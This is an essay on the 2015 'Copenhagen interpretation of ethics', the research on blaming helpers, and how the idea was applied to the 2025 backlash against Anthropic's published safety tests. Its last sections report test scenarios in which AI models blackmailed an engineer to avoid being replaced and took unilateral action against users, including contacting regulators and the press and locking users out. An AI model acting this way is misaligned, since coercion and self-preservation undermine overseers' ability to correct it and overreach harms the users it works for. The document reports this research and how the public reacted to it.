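# The Copenhagen interpretation of ethics and the blame placed on AI labs that do safety work

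## The 2015 essay and its argument

The Copenhagen interpretation of ethics is the idea that people who notice a problem, or do anything about it, get blamed for it even if they made it slightly better, while people who ignore it don't. A blogger who signed as Jai described it in 2015 in *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics*. He disliked this way of assigning blame, and he says early in the essay that he does not subscribe to it, though it seems pretty popular.

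The original blog has gone offline, but the essay survives in an archived copy and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their charity to do as much good as possible, where Jai reposted it. Later writers, including Rathi (2026) in *Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics*, call him Jai Dhyani. A bibliography also supports the surname, since it credits Jai Dhyani with *500 million, but not a single one more* (2014), an essay on smallpox that the forum's topic page on the *Smallpox Eradication Programme* lists under the account jai.

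The name is a joke about quantum mechanics. In the popular account of the Copenhagen interpretation in physics, a particle can spin clockwise and counterclockwise at once until somebody looks at it, which settles the direction. Similarly, nobody in particular is supposedly responsible for a social problem until someone looks at it, and then that person is. The analogy is loose, because looking at a family behind on its rent doesn't change the family as looking changes the particle; it changes only whom the public holds responsible. The first commenter under the essay made roughly this complaint. Another commenter noticed that only one of Jai's real cases depends on observing; in the rest, somebody acted. *Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics*, the entry for the term on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, leaves out observing and keeps only interacting.

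### The five cases

Jai argues by example. In each case he compares an act with what would have happened without it and finds that the act left somebody better off. He objects that the critics compare the act with something better, and that they ignore any person or company that could have acted on the problem and did nothing.

Jai's clearest case is Homebase, a $23 million New York City programme that offers job training, counselling and emergency money to people at risk of losing their homes. In 2010 the city was studying whether it worked. Buckley (2010) reported in the New York Times article *To Test Housing Program, Some Are Denied Aid* that 200 households in the study got the programme's help and 200 did not, and that researchers would follow them for two years. Jai says that Homebase was already helping as many people as it could, so the study's only change was to call some of the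 people it couldn't help a control group. The reporting mostly bears this out. Homebase gave full help to 5,500 households a year and turned away another 1,500 because the money ran out, and Dennis Culhane, a professor who was a consultant on the study, said the study only changed who was refused.

By the city's figures, though, the trial did raise an applicant's chance of missing out, from about one in five in a normal year to one in two. *Evaluation of the Homebase Community Prevention Program* (Rolston, Geyer and colleagues, 2013) reports that anyone who declined to take part could get no Homebase services while enrolment ran. Angie Almodovar, a single mother pregnant with her third child, learned five minutes after a caseworker typed in her details that she had lost the draw.

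The essay quotes one critic, the Manhattan borough president Scott Stringer, who said the city was making guinea pigs of vulnerable people. Jai leaves out other critics' arguments. Advocates for the homeless asked why the city needed to test a programme it already called highly successful, since over 90 percent of the families it helped stayed out of shelters. Legal aid lawyers added that less other help was available than usual. Seth Diamond, the city's commissioner for homeless services, gave the advocates a good answer when he said that people resourceful enough to find Homebase might have kept their homes without it. The city needed a comparison group to find out whether they would have.

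Homebase did help. Rolston and colleagues found that families with children who were offered the programme spent an average of 9.6 nights in shelters over the next 27 months, against 32.2 for the control group. The estimate is imprecise, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 42 nights, but the saving on shelter, $2,375 a family, slightly exceeded the $2,235 cost of the help. So families who lost the draw spent more nights in shelters, on average, than they would have with help, as the critics had feared. But the results don't show that the trial left more families without help than the budget would have anyway, so Jai's argument holds on that point.

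His next, messier example is from March 2012, when BBH Labs, part of an advertising agency, equipped 13 people from an Austin homeless shelter to sell wireless internet access to visitors at the South by Southwest festival. The participants kept the donations, at a suggested $2 for 15 minutes, and also received a daily payment, which was $20 according to Jai and $50 according to *‘Homeless Hotspots’ at SXSW Trigger Backlash* in In These Times. Jai points out that nobody would have written scathing editorials if the agency had done nothing. The participants seem to have benefited, and the Texas Tribune found that both they and the shelter seemed satisfied. In Digiday's *BBH’s Side of the Story on Homeless Hotspots*, the agency's head of innovation said that case managers at the shelter put the idea to residents and the agency took the first 13 who signed up.

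Jai quotes a line from Wired about dystopian science fiction but leaves out the T-shirts, which read "I am a 4G hotspot". Many critics objected mainly to the shirts. CBS News, in *SXSW "Homeless Hotspots" ignite controversy*, repeated an editor's remark that running a hotspot is different from being one. CBS also objected when the agency, BBH Labs, compared the project to street newspapers, which homeless people help to write, and the agency conceded the point. These objections concern how the agency treated the people it was paying, not whether it should have done more. Quiet Babylon's *He's not Houseless; He's Technomadic* gives Jai some support. It noted at the time that FedEx was paying uniformed people to walk about as phone chargers, and that the press treated this as merely wacky.

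Uber's surge pricing raises fares when more people want rides than there are cars. Jai defends it on the grounds that higher fares bring out more drivers, so a passenger who would have found no taxi in the rain can at least choose an expensive one. He says that people have repeatedly lambasted Uber for this but doesn't say why. A commenter supplied a reason, which is that if the number of cars barely changes, rides go to the wealthiest passengers instead of the luckiest. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo, 2025) provides good evidence against the commenter's view. It compared surge pricing with a single uniform price set by Uber and found that riders gain by 3.57% of gross revenue, with gains at every income level. But drivers lose 0.98%, and those who work long hours are hurt most. Jai's defence leaves out these losses because it compares surge pricing with having no taxi available.

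Of the essay's examples, the Thornley case holds up worst when checked. Evan Thornley, a co-founder of the internet company LookSmart, told a Sydney start-up conference in September 2014 that because employers undervalue women, he could hire better people with less competition, give them more responsibility and still often pay them less than a weaker man. Jai argues that this greed is useful, because bidding would close the pay gap if every employer chased the same bargain, and meanwhile the women Thornley hired had better jobs than they could get elsewhere. The essay presents the outrage as a response to Thornley's reasoning, but it omits the slide behind him, which SmartCompany (2014) reported as "Women like men, only cheaper." Thornley apologised for the slide and said he had always paid men and women the same for the same work. A critic who thought he deserved the flak, writing in Women's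 Agenda's *Women ARE like men*, still agreed with his point about pay, giving the national gap as 18.2%, and her objection was hardly to his hiring women.

In the last case, Detroit was cutting off water to people with unpaid bills, and the animal rights group PETA offered to pay the debts of families who went vegan for a month and give them a basket of vegan food. Jai calls this strictly more helpful than what nearly everyone else was doing, since a family that disliked the trade could refuse it. He doesn't mention that the offer PETA (2014) announced covered ten residents. Nonprofit Quarterly (2014) compared that with 80,000 or more overdue accounts and accused PETA of preying on desperate people in a city with few good food shops. A writer at Bustle thought PETA should simply have given the money, and said protein substitutes can cost two or three times as much as meat. PETA answered that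 rice, beans and lentils are cheap.

The Nonprofit Quarterly piece contains better evidence for Jai's argument than anything he quotes. It also faults the Detroit Water Project, a website through which over 4,000 donors had signed up to pay strangers' bills unconditionally. The complaint is about privacy, because the water department had apparently released account details without asking customers, and the tone is milder. Still, the article holds the site's founders responsible for the rights of Detroit's poor and makes no demands of people who hadn't donated.

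### The drowning child, and three claims in one

Jai then turns to the philosopher Peter Singer, who asks his readers to imagine passing a child drowning in a pond. Almost everyone agrees that they must wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer then argues that a small donation can save a child far away, so it is hard to see why refusing to give is any better than walking past the pond. Jai quotes a comic retelling of this and argues that the two cases feel different because we have noticed the child in the pond but not the distant ones. If noticing creates the duty, then anyone who faces the scale of suffering in the world becomes guilty of all of it, and it is more comfortable to look away.

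Singer argues that bystanders should do more, while Jai mostly wants people who help a little to be blamed less. The two views are compatible, since one can hold that a small helper does better than a bystander and that both should do more, but Jai doesn't say so explicitly in the essay.

The essay also combines three claims that need separate support. One is that people do assign blame this way. Jai supports it with five stories, all chosen because the helper got into trouble, so they can't show how common the habit is. A commenter gave the counterexample of soup kitchen volunteers, who could nearly always do more but whom nobody calls monsters. The commenter thought the difference was that Jai's helpers benefited from what they did. Jai had already written that, on this view, anyone who benefits from a problem they touch counts as "a complete monster". The narrower claim that people blame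 helpers who benefit fits most of his cases better than the general one, though not Homebase, where the city made no profit.

Another claim is that such blame is a mistake. That depends on whether an act is beyond criticism if it is better than the baseline, which most of the early objections disputed. The remaining claim is that the blame discourages help. *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics vs Quantifying Sacred Values*, a 2022 post on the essay, treats this as the main lesson, but Jai offers the least support for it. He says the world would be vastly better if everyone took opportunities to help others while helping themselves, but he doesn't name anyone whom the fear of blame has stopped.

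### The first objections

The essay drew about a hundred comments. One objection was that buying some things corrupts them. A commenter argued that paying blood donors turns a gift to the community into a commodity, and that Britain's unpaid system does better than the partly paid American one. Someone replied that countries' blood supplies differ for many reasons, and that Iran, where people may sell a kidney, has no real waiting list for transplants.

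A commenter raised a harder example from the Irish famine of the 1840s, when some Protestant missionaries offered food to starving Catholics who would convert, and said the Irish still hate them for it. Jai replied that he sympathised, because as a child he had had to profess beliefs he did not hold. But he still preferred a world where people can trade their religion for food to one where they starve, and he thought that more groups competing for converts would mean better offers. Another commenter imagined a man who gives a starving stranger a week's food in exchange for the pleasure of crushing his feet with a sledgehammer. The stranger is better off than dead, but crushing his feet does nothing to feed him. The commenter saw the same flaw in PETA's condition, since going vegan for a month does nothing to pay a water bill.

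Others worried about later effects. Firms that profit from homeless workers might lobby for homelessness. One person replied that doctors profit from illness and nobody fears they will spread it, but when someone brought up private prisons, a commenter conceded that the incentive there might encourage harm. A subtler objection was that partial relief removes the pressure for a proper remedy, as when someone sells morphine to a lazy man with a broken leg who was about to see a doctor. When a reader objected that judging acts by their results requires knowing the future, Jai replied that a best guess is enough. That is fair, but a best guess has to include later effects like these, and the essay counts only the immediate ones.

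The clearest objection used the example of a burning building with a baby and a parrot inside. Nobody is obliged to risk their life by going in, but someone who goes in, could save the baby, and comes out with only the parrot has done something monstrous, even though saving the parrot is better than saving neither. Someone replied that Jai's helpers, unlike the parrot's rescuer, could not have done more. That is doubtful for PETA, which could have paid the same ten bills and asked for nothing in return. Philosophers who study exploitation have worked on the same puzzle, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz later developed Jai's side of it as "asymmetric justice".

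Years later, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the essay argued like a soldier defending a position and might have looked for what was right in the other view. Jai partly agreed. He replied on the forum that he had written it for himself first. He had been afraid to get involved in things in case he felt responsible for them ever after, and afraid of doing a little because he could not commit to doing a lot. This is one person's testimony, and the blame he feared was his own, but it is the only direct evidence he gave that the habit keeps people from helping. He said that if he wrote a follow-up, he would attack less and say more about the alternative, which is that it is fine to help a little, and to gain by it if no one is worse off. He also warned against overlooking harms.

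People have since used the essay in arguments about frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When these companies release a new model, they often publish a system card, a report that describes their tests and the faults they found. A lab that looks for faults and publishes them gives its critics material that a rival that investigates less never produces, and some writers saw the pattern Jai described in the headlines that followed.

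## Later versions of the idea, and research on who gets blamed

### Counting the harm but not the good

In *Asymmetric Justice* (2019), Zvi Mowshowitz starts from Jai's definition and, like Jai, rejects the view it describes. He makes a stronger claim than Jai about how common the view is, because he believes that most people unconsciously act as if it were true.

When someone told him that justice means appropriately punishing people who have done bad things, he asked whether it is also unjust when someone saves a life and gets no reward. He then compares three ways of keeping score. In the asymmetric system, bad acts earn bad points and good acts earn nothing, so a record can only get worse. In the symmetric system, good acts earn points and bad acts lose them. The third system comes from *The Good Place*, a television comedy in which points decide who gets into heaven. Bad results always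 lose points, but good results count only if the person meant to do good, so a character who holds doors open to raise her score gets nothing.

Suppose a doctor does 10 units of good and 1 unit of harm in a year, while her neighbour does neither. The symmetric system gives the doctor 9 points and the neighbour 0. The asymmetric system gives the doctor one bad point and the neighbour none, so the neighbour ranks higher. The Good Place system also ranks the neighbour higher if the doctor worked only for the money.

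Plenty of acts are harmless, but Mowshowitz argues that even a careful person who does enough things will make mistakes. If each act carries a 1% chance of doing harm, someone who does 300 things has only about a 5% chance of harming nobody, however much good the other acts do. He concludes that the asymmetric system is in effect against action, and that every person or company that does anything ends up counted as bad under it. In the comedy, an ordinary shopper loses twelve points for buying a tomato because the owner of the tomato company mistreats his workers, and nobody has got into heaven for centuries.

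The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't explain Jai's cases. By Jai's account, the agency that paid homeless people to sell internet access harmed nobody, so the asymmetric system would give it zero, the same as everyone who stayed away. To blame the agency but not bystanders, critics have to treat the agency's failure to do more as a harm without treating bystanders' failure the same way. Mowshowitz's scoring doesn't include that step. It better fits people like the doctor, who do a lot of good and some harm.

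Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion from a more respected premise. Many moral theories hold that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that, given the plausible long-run effects of our everyday acts, such theories imply that we should try to do as little as possible. They find it most promising to reply by accepting, in practice, a very demanding duty to do good, with the far future in mind. Under such a duty, bystanders would no longer be judged leniently, but it would do little for Jai's aim of making people feel free to help a little.

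Omission bias is psychologists' term for the habit of judging harm by action more severely than equal harm by inaction. It would make people mind 1 unit of harm the doctor caused more than 1 unit her neighbour allowed, but it wouldn't make them think worse of someone who did no harm.

### Help that benefits the helper

The best evidence that people sometimes rank a helper below someone who helps nobody comes from Newman and Cain's *Tainted Altruism* (2014). They asked 162 adults about a man who volunteers for several hours a week at a woman's workplace because he wants to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others that she worked at a coffee shop. He did a good job in both stories, but people rated him less moral at the shelter (4.75 on a scale from 1 to 9) than at the coffee shop (5.62). Another group, who read both stories, rated his morality about the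 same in each and said that the shelter work did more good, so people seem to drop the judgement once they see the two cases side by side.

This supports the narrower version of Jai's claim, that people blame helpers who benefit, but the effect is weaker than his phrase "a complete monster" suggests. The gap is less than one point, and a score of 4.75 is near the middle of the scale.

Newman and Cain think the gap comes from what people compare the act with. When someone does good for selfish reasons, people imagine the same deed done unselfishly and judge him worse for it, but when someone is merely selfish, it doesn't occur to them that he could have helped. Newman and Cain tested this by telling 145 people about a business owner who wanted more customers and either gave millions to charity or spent them on advertising. The donor scored 5.70 and the advertiser 6.34, a difference just short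 of statistical significance. The order reversed when the story included a reminder, like those Jai gives his readers, that the donor could have bought advertising instead or that the advertiser could have given to charity. The donor then scored 6.53 and the advertiser 5.49.

A test with a real company gave a more mixed result. Gap had pledged half the profits from some of its products to fight AIDS and malaria. When Newman and Cain pointed out that Gap kept the other half, people liked the company less than did people who had heard nothing about the campaign (5.16 against 5.74), but rated its morality about the same (5.93 against 5.86). People who read about the donation with no mention of the profit rated Gap's morality at 7.12, so mentioning the profit removed the improvement in its moral rating.

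Newman and Cain also offer some evidence on whether blame reduces help. Daniel Pallotta's company raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years and paid him nearly $400,000 a year. When the public learned of this, people criticised it fiercely, and the company soon collapsed. Pallotta said that takings at one annual event then fell from $71 million to $11 million. In Newman and Cain's experiment, 93 people chose between a promoter modelled on Pallotta, who took 5% of what he raised, and a cheaper one who usually raised less. To avoid hiring the first promoter, people who imagined running a charity gave up an average of $173,470, compared with $59,090 for people who imagined running a company seeking money from investors. The experiment's choices were hypothetical, and Pallotta is only one case, but in both the experiment and his case, the charity loses money because people dislike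 the fundraiser's profit.

Research on hypocrites suggests a rival explanation. Jordan and colleagues (2017) showed that people punish wrongdoers more harshly when the wrongdoers have condemned the same behavior. They argue that people resent the false signal more than the inconsistency, because someone who condemns a fault implies that they don't have it.

*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) applies this to people who do good. Good deeds usually earn praise, trust and status, and Hafenbrädl thinks people reserve these rewards for helpers who sacrificed something. A helper who profits and still seems to want praise looks like a cheat, so people rate them below someone who never sought praise. If this is right, a helper who admits to profiting should avoid that judgment.

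Hafenbrädl ran six experiments with 4,732 adults in the United States and Spain. He repeated the shelter story with 798 Americans and found the same gap, 4.63 against 5.33. He also cites a successful replication by Alcala and colleagues in 2022. When he changed the story so that the man tells the woman at his interview that he is only there because he wants to date her, the gap disappeared, with scores of 5.07 at the shelter and 5.09 at the coffee shop.

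In another experiment, 601 people read about a resort owner who cares only about money. He scored 6.53 when he cleared a dirty beach and advertised it, but 6.98 when hardly anyone knew he had cleared it. The second score is not reliably different from the 7.15 he got for refurbishing his kitchen and pool. People didn't hold touching the problem or profiting from it against him unless he also sought credit. This counts against Jai's broad claim that interacting with a problem is enough to be blamed for it. But the result depends on the comparison. In an earlier version, the owner who advertised his clean-up scored higher than one who built a private road, and the usual effect appeared only after Hafenbrädl adjusted for how much good people thought each had done.

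These experiments also test Mowshowitz's scoring, which predicts the results less well. The quiet resort owner got no credit for the clean beach, as the asymmetric system predicts. But 1,195 people who read about a drug company's owner did give her credit. She scored 7.45 when she planned to make $7 million, and 7.99 when she told investors about both the profit and a plan to give the drug to poor people for free. When she stressed the free drug and didn't mention the profit, she scored 6.32. In a laboratory study of 401 people, helpers who had no stated motive or who wanted to feel good were rated well above people who did something neutral, such as buying two novels. People who helped to win praise or status were rated below the book buyers. Most people therefore seem closer to the Good Place system, where motive decides whether a good deed counts, although they are more lenient than the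 show about wanting to feel good.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, suggests why bystanders escape blame, which none of the above explains. He proposes that people are always looking for evidence of who would care if they were in trouble. If Bob is suffering and Alice is abroad and doesn't know, her failure to help reveals nothing about whether she cares. But if she meets Bob, deals with him in a relaxed, businesslike way and leaves him still suffering, she seems not to care, even if Bob is slightly better off. Byrnes also predicts, as Jai's definition does not, that people will praise Alice if she gives everything she has and sobs on television because it wasn't enough, even though the problem remains.

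Byrnes bases this on everyday experience and a theory of the brain, and has no experimental evidence for it. Still, it would explain why people admire soup kitchen volunteers, who visibly give up their time, and why people were angry at a city that chose who got housing help by lottery.

### Do people object to experiments?

New York City made no profit from studying its homelessness programme, so research on helpers who benefit doesn't cover Jai's clearest case. A dispute about whether people dislike experiments as such is more relevant. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) studied how people react when a leader tests two acceptable policies against each other. The research included 5,873 people in 16 studies, according to Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*. Each person read about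 a leader who either adopted one policy for everyone, adopted the other, or ran an experiment before choosing. In one story, a hospital director wants to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections, and can use posters, use badges, or run a randomised test of both. On average, people rated the experiments as less appropriate than the policies.

That would strongly support Jai, since it would mean that a leader who tries to find out what works gets more blame than one who guesses. But Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, pointed out that averages can produce this result even if nobody minds experiments. For example, if 30% of people can't eat a dessert with dairy and a different 30% can't eat one with peanuts, 30% would object to each dessert, but 60% would object to an experiment that hands out both at random. They argued that the fair comparison is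 between the experiment and whichever policy each person likes least.

Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate how people would rate an experiment compared with their least-liked policy. They paired ratings from different people, using new data on how closely one person's views of the two policies tend to match. In the seven scenarios they re-analysed, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the least-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. This fitted an earlier paper by Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, *Critical condition*, which had found in six studies that people accepted a company's experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it.

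They had a different objection to the hospital story. Only readers of the version with an experiment learn that the director knew of two ways to save lives and gave each doctor just one of them. People might object to that without objecting to experiments.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then showed all three options to each of 1,955 people, so nothing had to be estimated. In every scenario except one about the design of self-driving cars, four of the five, people rated the experiment below the policy they liked least. About 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert example can't explain. While 44% ranked the experiment as the worst option, 37% ranked it as the best, and 59% ranked it as the best in a scenario about choosing drugs at a walk-in clinic.

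Mazar and colleagues repeated one of the original studies and got the same result, but after six modified versions they concluded that experiment aversion was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the exact repeat had worked, and that the modified versions differed from the original in several ways, such as asking people to judge several hospitals. On balance, a sizeable minority of people seem to object to some experiments even when they accept each option being tested, and their reaction seems to depend a lot on how the experiment is described.

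New York's study is a harder case than these scenarios because half the families got no help from the programme, which many people would object to even without a study. But the city was already turning families away, and the study drew attention to the refusals. Dietvorst and colleagues say that people sometimes react to facts they learn only from the description of an experiment. This is close to Jai's idea that looking at a problem creates the blame, but it is more charitable to the critics, who may have been responding to a real shortage they hadn't known about.

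### When a helpful act is still wrong

If people do judge helpers harshly, they may sometimes be right. Jai's argument suggests that no one deserves blame for an act that leaves people better off than doing nothing would, but philosophers have good counterexamples.

In *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics and the Exploitation Problem*, a blogger who sides with Jai applies the idea to exploitation, using the example of George, a stranger who will go blind unless he can find $1,000 for surgery. Most people think you have no duty to give him the money. If you instead offered him a job in your factory at $10 a day, with long hours and bad conditions, he could afford the surgery after a hundred days. George wants the job, but most people say it would be wrong to exploit him. The philosopher Joe Horton points out that these two judgements together imply that you ought to let George go blind,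 although he would much rather be exploited.

One answer, following Peter Singer, is that you do have to give George the money. The blogger grants that most people don't live that way. He instead accepts that the deal divides the gains unfairly but prefers it to blindness. He adds that the chance of a profit encourages people to look for ways to solve others' problems. A commenter replies that a minimum wage would help George more, as long as it isn't so high that the owner withdraws the offer.

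I think the disagreement turns largely on that condition.

If George's work earns the owner $50 a day, the owner can afford a much better wage, and public disapproval of the $10 wage may push the owner to pay it. If his work earns $11, there is little room for a raise, and the same disapproval may lead to George losing his sight.

Some trades offend people for reasons other than an unfair split. *The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics vs Quantifying Sacred Values* uses the psychologist Philip Tetlock's idea of a sacred value, which a community refuses to weigh against ordinary goods such as money. On this reading, people disliked the Austin internet scheme because it seemed to buy homeless people's dignity for a small sum, and a more generous agency might have angered them too. The post still sides with Jai, because people who accept an offer presumably expect it to improve their lives.

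Horton's "all or nothing problem" (2017) is a more direct threat to Jai's argument because it involves no trade. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can do nothing, lose both your arms saving one child, or lose both your arms saving both children. You aren't morally required to give up your arms, so you may do nothing. But if you give them up and save only one child, you have let the other die for no reason, and that seems wrong. It then seems to follow that you ought to save nobody rather than save one, which is absurd. The commenter who imagined a rescuer carrying a parrot out of a fire and leaving the baby had found much the same puzzle.

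Horton's solution is, roughly, that you may do nothing only because helping would require such a large sacrifice. If you are willing to make that sacrifice anyway, you lose that excuse and should save both. This explains how a rescuer who saves only one can deserve blame that a bystander escapes, without implying that the rescuer should have done nothing.

Someone who improves a situation can still be blamed if they could easily have done better at no extra cost. The advertising agency could have printed different T-shirts. New York's housing programme had no money left to help more families, so this objection doesn't apply to it. George's employer falls in between because a higher wage would cost him money, and his critics need a further argument about what share of the gains he may fairly keep.

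The same reasoning gives little support to the people who rated the homeless shelter volunteer lower. He did a good job, and purer motives would not have made his work more useful. Newman and Cain suggest that people may care about motives because they help predict who will be generous in future. That would be a sensible reason to trust him less, but not a reason to think that serving coffee would have been better.

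## 2025: the reaction to Anthropic's published safety tests

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a system card of about 120 pages, nearly all of it about safety testing. For the first time, the company included a detailed alignment assessment, a search for signs that a model will act against its makers or has aims they don't want. Most of the headlines came from two findings, one about blackmail and the other about the model reporting users to the authorities.

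### What Anthropic tested and found

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared the model's values, and more often when they implied the new system had different values.

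The 84% figure comes from runs of one scenario, which Anthropic had built so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. Anthropic said such extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit in the final model, which nearly always described openly what it was doing. Earlier models had also blackmailed the engineer, though less often.

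For the other finding, testers showed the model serious wrongdoing by its users, let it run commands on a computer, and told it something like "take initiative". The model frequently locked users out of systems or emailed the media and law enforcement. In one test, it worked for a simulated drug company, with instructions to act boldly for values such as integrity and public welfare. It found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious side effects, and it emailed US regulators and copied in a news organisation before the user could step in.

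Anthropic wrote that this kind of whistleblowing is perhaps appropriate in principle but could go wrong if the model has misleading information, and it warned users to be careful with such instructions. It also admitted that subtler instructions had led to similar, somewhat less extreme actions. It searched transcripts of automated audits for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for, and found 58 cases for Claude Opus 4 and 45 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

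### The backlash

Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, summarised the assessment in a Twitter thread. Most of the thread was careful, but one post said that if the model thought a user was doing something egregiously immoral, such as faking data in a drug trial, it would "use command-line tools to contact the press, contact regulators" or try to lock the user out. The post did not mention the test's unusual instructions or the model's free access to tools. Bowman added these details and later deleted the post, saying that people were quoting it out of context. He said that the behaviour was not a new feature and could not happen in normal use.

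Mowshowitz collected the reaction in *Claude 4 You*. The entrepreneur Austen Allred asked Anthropic's staff whether they had lost their minds, in a post that had 1.1 million views and that he has since deleted. Another post, with 1.2 million views, said that a researcher had deleted a tweet about "dystopian Claude". Someone wanted the company shut down, and someone else said he would have fired Bowman. TechCrunch's headline was that the model turned to blackmail when engineers tried to take it offline. TechCrunch explained in the article that the company was fictional and that Anthropic had made blackmail the last resort, but people who read only the headline could easily have thought the engineers were real.

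Some reactions were favorable. The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *The integrity behind ethical AI* praised Anthropic's openness, which it found just as jolting as the blackmail. Neel Nanda, a researcher at the rival lab Google DeepMind, called the reporting laudable and very helpful to other labs.

Much of the anger came from people who mistakenly thought that Anthropic had deliberately built a model that reports its users. Blaming the company for that would have been reasonable, and would not be an example of the habit Jai described. Better examples are people who understood that Anthropic had discovered a fault and still held it against the company. Allred accepted that the behaviour was unintended but attributed it to an over-the-top focus on safety. One customer wrote that they would avoid Anthropic because it was the only company they knew had the problem, though OpenAI and every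 other AI company might have it too.

Some of Anthropic's defenders also got the facts wrong. A developer known as Theo told his followers that none of these behaviours existed in the versions the public could use. Bowman's thread had said that none of them was totally gone in the final model, though they were difficult to trigger.

### Did other companies' models do the same?

Mowshowitz argues that people attacked Anthropic for faults that it had looked for and other labs had not. He thinks all models this capable probably have these problems, so the main difference is that Anthropic runs the tests, publishes the results and tries to fix what it finds. He quotes David Manheim, who imagined that only one car company published how many people its cars killed. That company would look monstrously unsafe, yet it would have the clearest incentive to bring the number down.

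Mowshowitz does not mention the Copenhagen interpretation in this post, although he had built on Jai's essay six years earlier. He describes the pattern but attributes it mostly to missing context and to malice, since he believes some people hate Anthropic for trying to act responsibly. This explanation is narrower than Jai's, which concerns how people in general assign blame.

The early evidence about other models was informal. Theo needed 15 minutes to get OpenAI's o4-mini to report a user, and then did the same with Grok 3 mini, from Elon Musk's xAI. The journalist Kelsey Piper got the same result from OpenAI's o3. These tests showed that other models could report users, but not how often they would.

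In June 2025 Anthropic published a more systematic study, *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies in similar fictional scenarios. In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed someone in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. This strongly supports Mowshowitz's main claim, but the study doesn't support his claim that o3 would blackmail people with far less provocation than Claude. In a version of the scenario that the researchers adapted for o3, it blackmailed someone in only 9% of runs.

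### Three explanations

Suppose two labs have models with the same fault. One tests for it and publishes the results, and the other doesn't test for it.

People may be criticising only the faults they know about. If so, nobody resents the testing itself, and the lab that publishes gets all the blame only until somebody tests the other lab's model. After that, both should get about the same.

Jai makes the stronger claim that engaging with a problem attracts blame in itself. If that is true, people should still blame the publishing lab more than the other lab, even after they learn that both models have the fault. The other lab should also benefit from being able to say that it never looked into the matter.

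People may instead judge a lab by whether it keeps its safety promises. Blame would then depend less on who published the faults than on what each company has said about itself. A lab that advertises its caution would get more blame than a rival that promised nothing, even if outsiders had found the faults at both companies. But a lab that had promised to test its models and didn't would be blamed for its silence. The hypocrisy experiments only partly support this explanation, because participants resented a false signal of virtue, and a lab that publishes its own faults is correcting that signal.

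The events of May and June 2025 fit the simplest explanation well. The customer who avoided Anthropic gave that explanation almost word for word. After Lynch and colleagues tested the other models, TechCrunch reported in a headline that most AI models, not just Claude, would resort to blackmail. The explanation also fits the reaction to Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which threatened users and tried to break up a marriage. Microsoft had published no warning about this behavior, but users discovered it and the company got plenty of bad press.

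Some evidence does support Jai's explanation. One Twitter user complained that Grok 3 had proposed mass murder without any jailbreak and that nobody had reacted. But this is one person's impression, and xAI had emphasized safety much less than Anthropic had, so the complaint fits the promise explanation equally well. Anthropic's work on model welfare may be a better example for Jai. Mowshowitz writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that people who care deeply about the subject consider that work weak.

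### Labs that published late, and OpenAI's figures on distress

Labs that published little about safety were also criticised in 2025, so ignoring a problem did not protect them from blame. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a model card, its name for a system card, and critics complained that the short one it published about three weeks later contained very little information. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model, and critics objected. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July without a system card, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its word.

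The letter referred to commitments, including openness about safety testing, that Google, OpenAI and xAI had all signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul. So these cases support the promise explanation more than the other explanations. They also count against Jai's explanation, though perhaps not by much, because most of these critics were specialists and politicians. Late model cards drew nothing like the furious posts with a million views that Anthropic got for publishing its safety tests.

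OpenAI provided another test in October 2025, when it published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, with estimates of how many ChatGPT users seem to be in distress. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small differences in measurement can change the results a lot, and that its system flags some conversations wrongly. It also said that, with help from more than 170 clinicians, it had cut the responses that fell short of its own standards by 65% to 80%.

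Journalists multiplied the percentages by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, which gave Newser its headline, *In a Week, 1.2M ChatGPT Users Show Suicidal Intent* (2025). Newser also relayed BBC interviews in which the law professor Robin Feldman credited OpenAI for sharing the figures and the doctor Jason Nagata cautioned that a small percentage of so many users is still a lot of people. In Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, a columnist whose boyfriend works at Anthropic called the numbers disturbingly large but thought it was good that OpenAI had published them.

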